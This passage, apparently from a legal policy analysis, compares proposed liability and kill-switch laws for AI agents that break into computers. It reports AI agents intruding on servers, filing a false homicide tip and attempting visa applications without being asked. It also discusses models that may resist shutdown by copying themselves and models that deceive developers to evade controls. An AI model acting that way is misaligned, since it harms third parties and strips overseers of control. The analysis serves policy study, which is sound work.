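LawAI proposes strict liability for developers and some deployers when someone attacks critical infrastructure, or when the harm comes from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Neither this proposal nor Ohm's strict liability would normally cover Case 2, because an extra program on an ordinary firm's server injures nobody and the firm may not operate critical infrastructure. The CLAIM Act is more likely to cover it, provided the cost of investigating and cleaning up the server counts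 as harm.

The AI LEAD Act, an older bill that senators introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager*, the Attorney General, state attorneys general and private parties could sue developers for defective design or failure to warn users, among other grounds. The other firm's lawyers might argue that an agent that attacks strangers' servers during a routine software test has a defective design, and they wouldn't have to prove that anyone foresaw this particular attack.

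The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to addressing the problem explicitly. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, which the news site Transformer published in December 2026, it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A developer in Case 2 could hardly defend itself by saying it didn't intend the break-in. But the rule applies only to developers, and the company running the agent in Case 2 may have bought it from someone else. If the engineer ignored the developer's instructions and left the connection open, the developer could be liable for her mistake.

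Companies object that under strict liability a careful developer pays as much as a careless one. A firm that blasts rock is in the same position, since it normally has to pay for its neighbours' cracked walls however careful it was. It can buy insurance, raise its prices or use a quieter method. The comparison is reasonable for agents that a company sends out to hack, but weaker for an agent that books meeting rooms, where the danger is small and the benefit to customers may be large.

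Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also says creators should be liable for what they build, and argues that existing liability law will ensure this better than new rules. Ohm partly agrees, since he thinks state tort law is flexible enough to support some civil claims. Neither argument affects a criminal charge under the CFAA, for which a prosecutor must still prove intent.

### Judging the agent by what it did

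In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose objective standards for AI that would apply beyond hacking. Many laws make liability depend on intention, which today's AI systems don't have in the way people do, so a company might escape a rule by replacing an employee with software. To prevent this, courts could ascribe an intention to the software based on its behaviour, or ask whether the people who designed and deployed it took enough care to reduce the risk.

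If a court applied the first of these methods to Case 2, it would find that the agent intended to get in, because anyone who saw a person do the same thing would conclude that the person meant to. The court would then hold the company responsible, as it would for an employee. This would turn Ohm's exercise of replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" into a legal rule.

This remains an academic proposal, and no court has applied it to the CFAA. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit described an AI assistant as a tool, which is at odds with the proposal. The rule of lenity would also make it hard for judges to adopt it themselves, so Congress would have to write it into the Act.

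Ascribing intent to a company could make it guilty of intending something that nobody in it intended. Defenders can reply that companies are already liable for employees who disobey them, as Hilton was when its purchasing agent joined a boycott. But Hilton's agent was a person who made a choice. The fiction of intent is tolerable when it leads to a fine on a company that profits from its agents. It would be wrong to imprison an engineer on that basis, so a statute of this kind should apply only to organisations.

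Ayres and Balkin's other method is to ask whether people took enough care. This avoids the fiction and closely resembles Hawley and Murphy's standard for developers.

### Duties before any harm

Some bills would require precautions before a break-in happens. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Lieu's office, 2026).

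The triggers in the House AI kill switch bill include a model evading shutdown, loss of control, ten deaths and $100 million in damage, according to *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), from Representative Ted Lieu's office. Penalties could reach $20 million a day, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from the same office.

A shutdown order would have worked well against the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they all depended on models that OpenAI was running. It wouldn't work against a copy on somebody else's server. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that models may resist being switched off, including by copying themselves across the internet. The order is therefore most useful before a copy gets out, and nearly useless in Case 4. It may not apply to the company in Case 2, because the bill is aimed at developers of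 the most advanced models, and Anthropic's tests suggest that a worm for household devices would use a small one.

In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed security standards for AI agents in the Stop Rogue AI Act (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Moran has also proposed an AI Incident Reporting Act, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Lori Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte released in June, would require large developers to report safety incidents, submit to outside audits and follow published plans for catastrophic risks. Developers who failed to comply would face civil penalties and injunctions (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026, *Frequently Asked Questions*).

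Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. Lau and colleagues report that it would require outside evaluators to tell the government about imminent risks within 72 hours. But a court could block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Case 2 would fall far below these thresholds. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would reconsider them.

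California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, already requires developers to report some incidents. They must report the theft or other unauthorised removal of a frontier model's weights, but only if it results in death or bodily injury. They must also report a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a model copied itself to someone else's server without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the developer might not have to report it.

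These duties could also affect criminal cases. The founder in Case 4 probably has no legal duty to stop the copies today. A law requiring her to shut down the ones she could reach would create that duty, though Congress would still have to make ignoring it a crime. A reporting duty would also fit the collective knowledge doctrine in *Bank of New England*, where the crime was a failure to file reports. If three employees each knew part of what an agent had done and the company reported nothing, a court could attribute their combined knowledge to the company.

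### Researchers, disclosure and open weights

Security researchers have reason to worry about any broader hacking law. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, report that 23 AI experts called in 2024 for legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith. The experts were already concerned about how the CFAA applied to such testing. The Justice Department's policy is not to prosecute good-faith security research, but a later Attorney General could change that policy.

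A recklessness standard gives careful researchers a fair amount of protection. Guan and colleagues built an AI worm, but they ran it on an isolated network and added features to contain it, so it would be hard to call their work an unjustified risk. The UK's AI Security Institute would find its tests harder to defend if American law applied to them, because it connected agents to the internet with their hacking filters off. Congress could add a research exemption to the statute, but it would be safer to limit the exemption to properly contained tests. A broad one would defeat the statute's purpose, since OpenAI was also doing security research when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

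Criminal liability might also discourage companies from looking for incidents and disclosing them. The public knows about the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into because Anthropic looked for such intrusions and published what it found. Lawyers might well advise a company not to look if the findings could lead to prison sentences. Companies continued to disclose incidents in October, after the senators announced their bill. Anthropic, for example, revealed that its agents had submitted a false homicide tip in Philadelphia and tried to apply for visas on a State Department website. These disclosures are encouraging, but the bill was not yet law when companies made them.

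A reporting duty would answer part of this objection. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, set up in October, told companies to report incidents and said it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but it didn't create a legal duty. The Clean Water Act offers a better model. A person in charge of a facility must report an oil spill immediately and commits a crime by failing to. In return, prosecutors can't use the report against that person in a criminal case, except one for lying. They can still use it against the company and prosecute the person with other evidence. A similar rule for AI intrusions would give an engineer a strong reason to report one immediately instead of hoping that nobody notices.

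Developers of open-weight models are in the most difficult position. Once they publish the weights, they can't recall them, switch off the copies or stop strangers from removing the safeguards. If the Hawley and Murphy standard requires safeguards to work even after someone has deliberately removed them, no developer could safely publish a capable model. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defence and transparency.

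A court could avoid that result by judging the developer's care at the time of release. It would ask whether the developer had tested the model's hacking ability, and whether publishing the weights was reasonable given the test results and how easily others could remove the safeguards. Similarly, the AI LEAD Act could make a deployer liable if it substantially modifies a system. Judging care at release is fair to developers, but it may leave no one to hold liable in practice if a careful developer publishes a model and an unknown person removes its safeguards. American prosecutors would also struggle to bring staff of Chinese companies to court, and those companies make some of the leading open-weight models, including Qwen.

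### Which proposals cover which cases

The table compares the designs. The man in Case 1 is already guilty under the CFAA, so the Case 1 column shows whether anyone else could become liable.

| Design | Status in December 2026 | Case 1: ordered to spread | Case 2: unasked break-in | Case 3: no break-in | Case 4: no operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in October; not law | The developer, if its safeguards were not reasonable | Probably, if the operator was reckless or the developer's safeguards were not reasonable | No | Hijacked servers only, if an earlier operator or developer was at fault |
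| Crime of careless release | An idea; the CFAA had a reckless version from 1994 to 1996 | Possibly the developer | Yes, if the release was reckless or, in a stricter version, negligent | No | Hijacked servers only, against whoever released the original |
| Strict civil liability (CLAIM Act, Ohm, LawAI) | One draft bill and two proposals | Possibly the developer | CLAIM Act probably; the others only for grave harm | No | Hijacked servers only, if a liable company can still pay |
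| Product liability (AI LEAD Act) | Introduced in 2025; not law | Possibly the developer | Yes, if the agent was defective | No | Hijacked servers only, if the developer still exists |
| Liability for unintended acts (SAFE AI Act) | Discussion draft | Unclear, because a user ordered the act | Yes, against the developer | Unlikely, as no third party is harmed | Hijacked servers only, if the developer still exists |
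| Objective standards (Ayres and Balkin) | Academic proposal | Possibly the developer, if it took too little care | Yes, against the company | No | Hijacked servers only, if the company can still be charged |
| Shutdown duties (AI Kill Switch Act) | Introduced in July; not law | Developers of the most advanced models | The same developers, if the incident is grave enough | Possibly, if the developer has lost control | Little use once copies run on other people's machines |
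| Incident reports | California law in force; federal proposals pending | Large developers, for serious incidents | Large developers, for serious incidents | Only if the definition includes loss of control without harm | Only if a developer remains to report |
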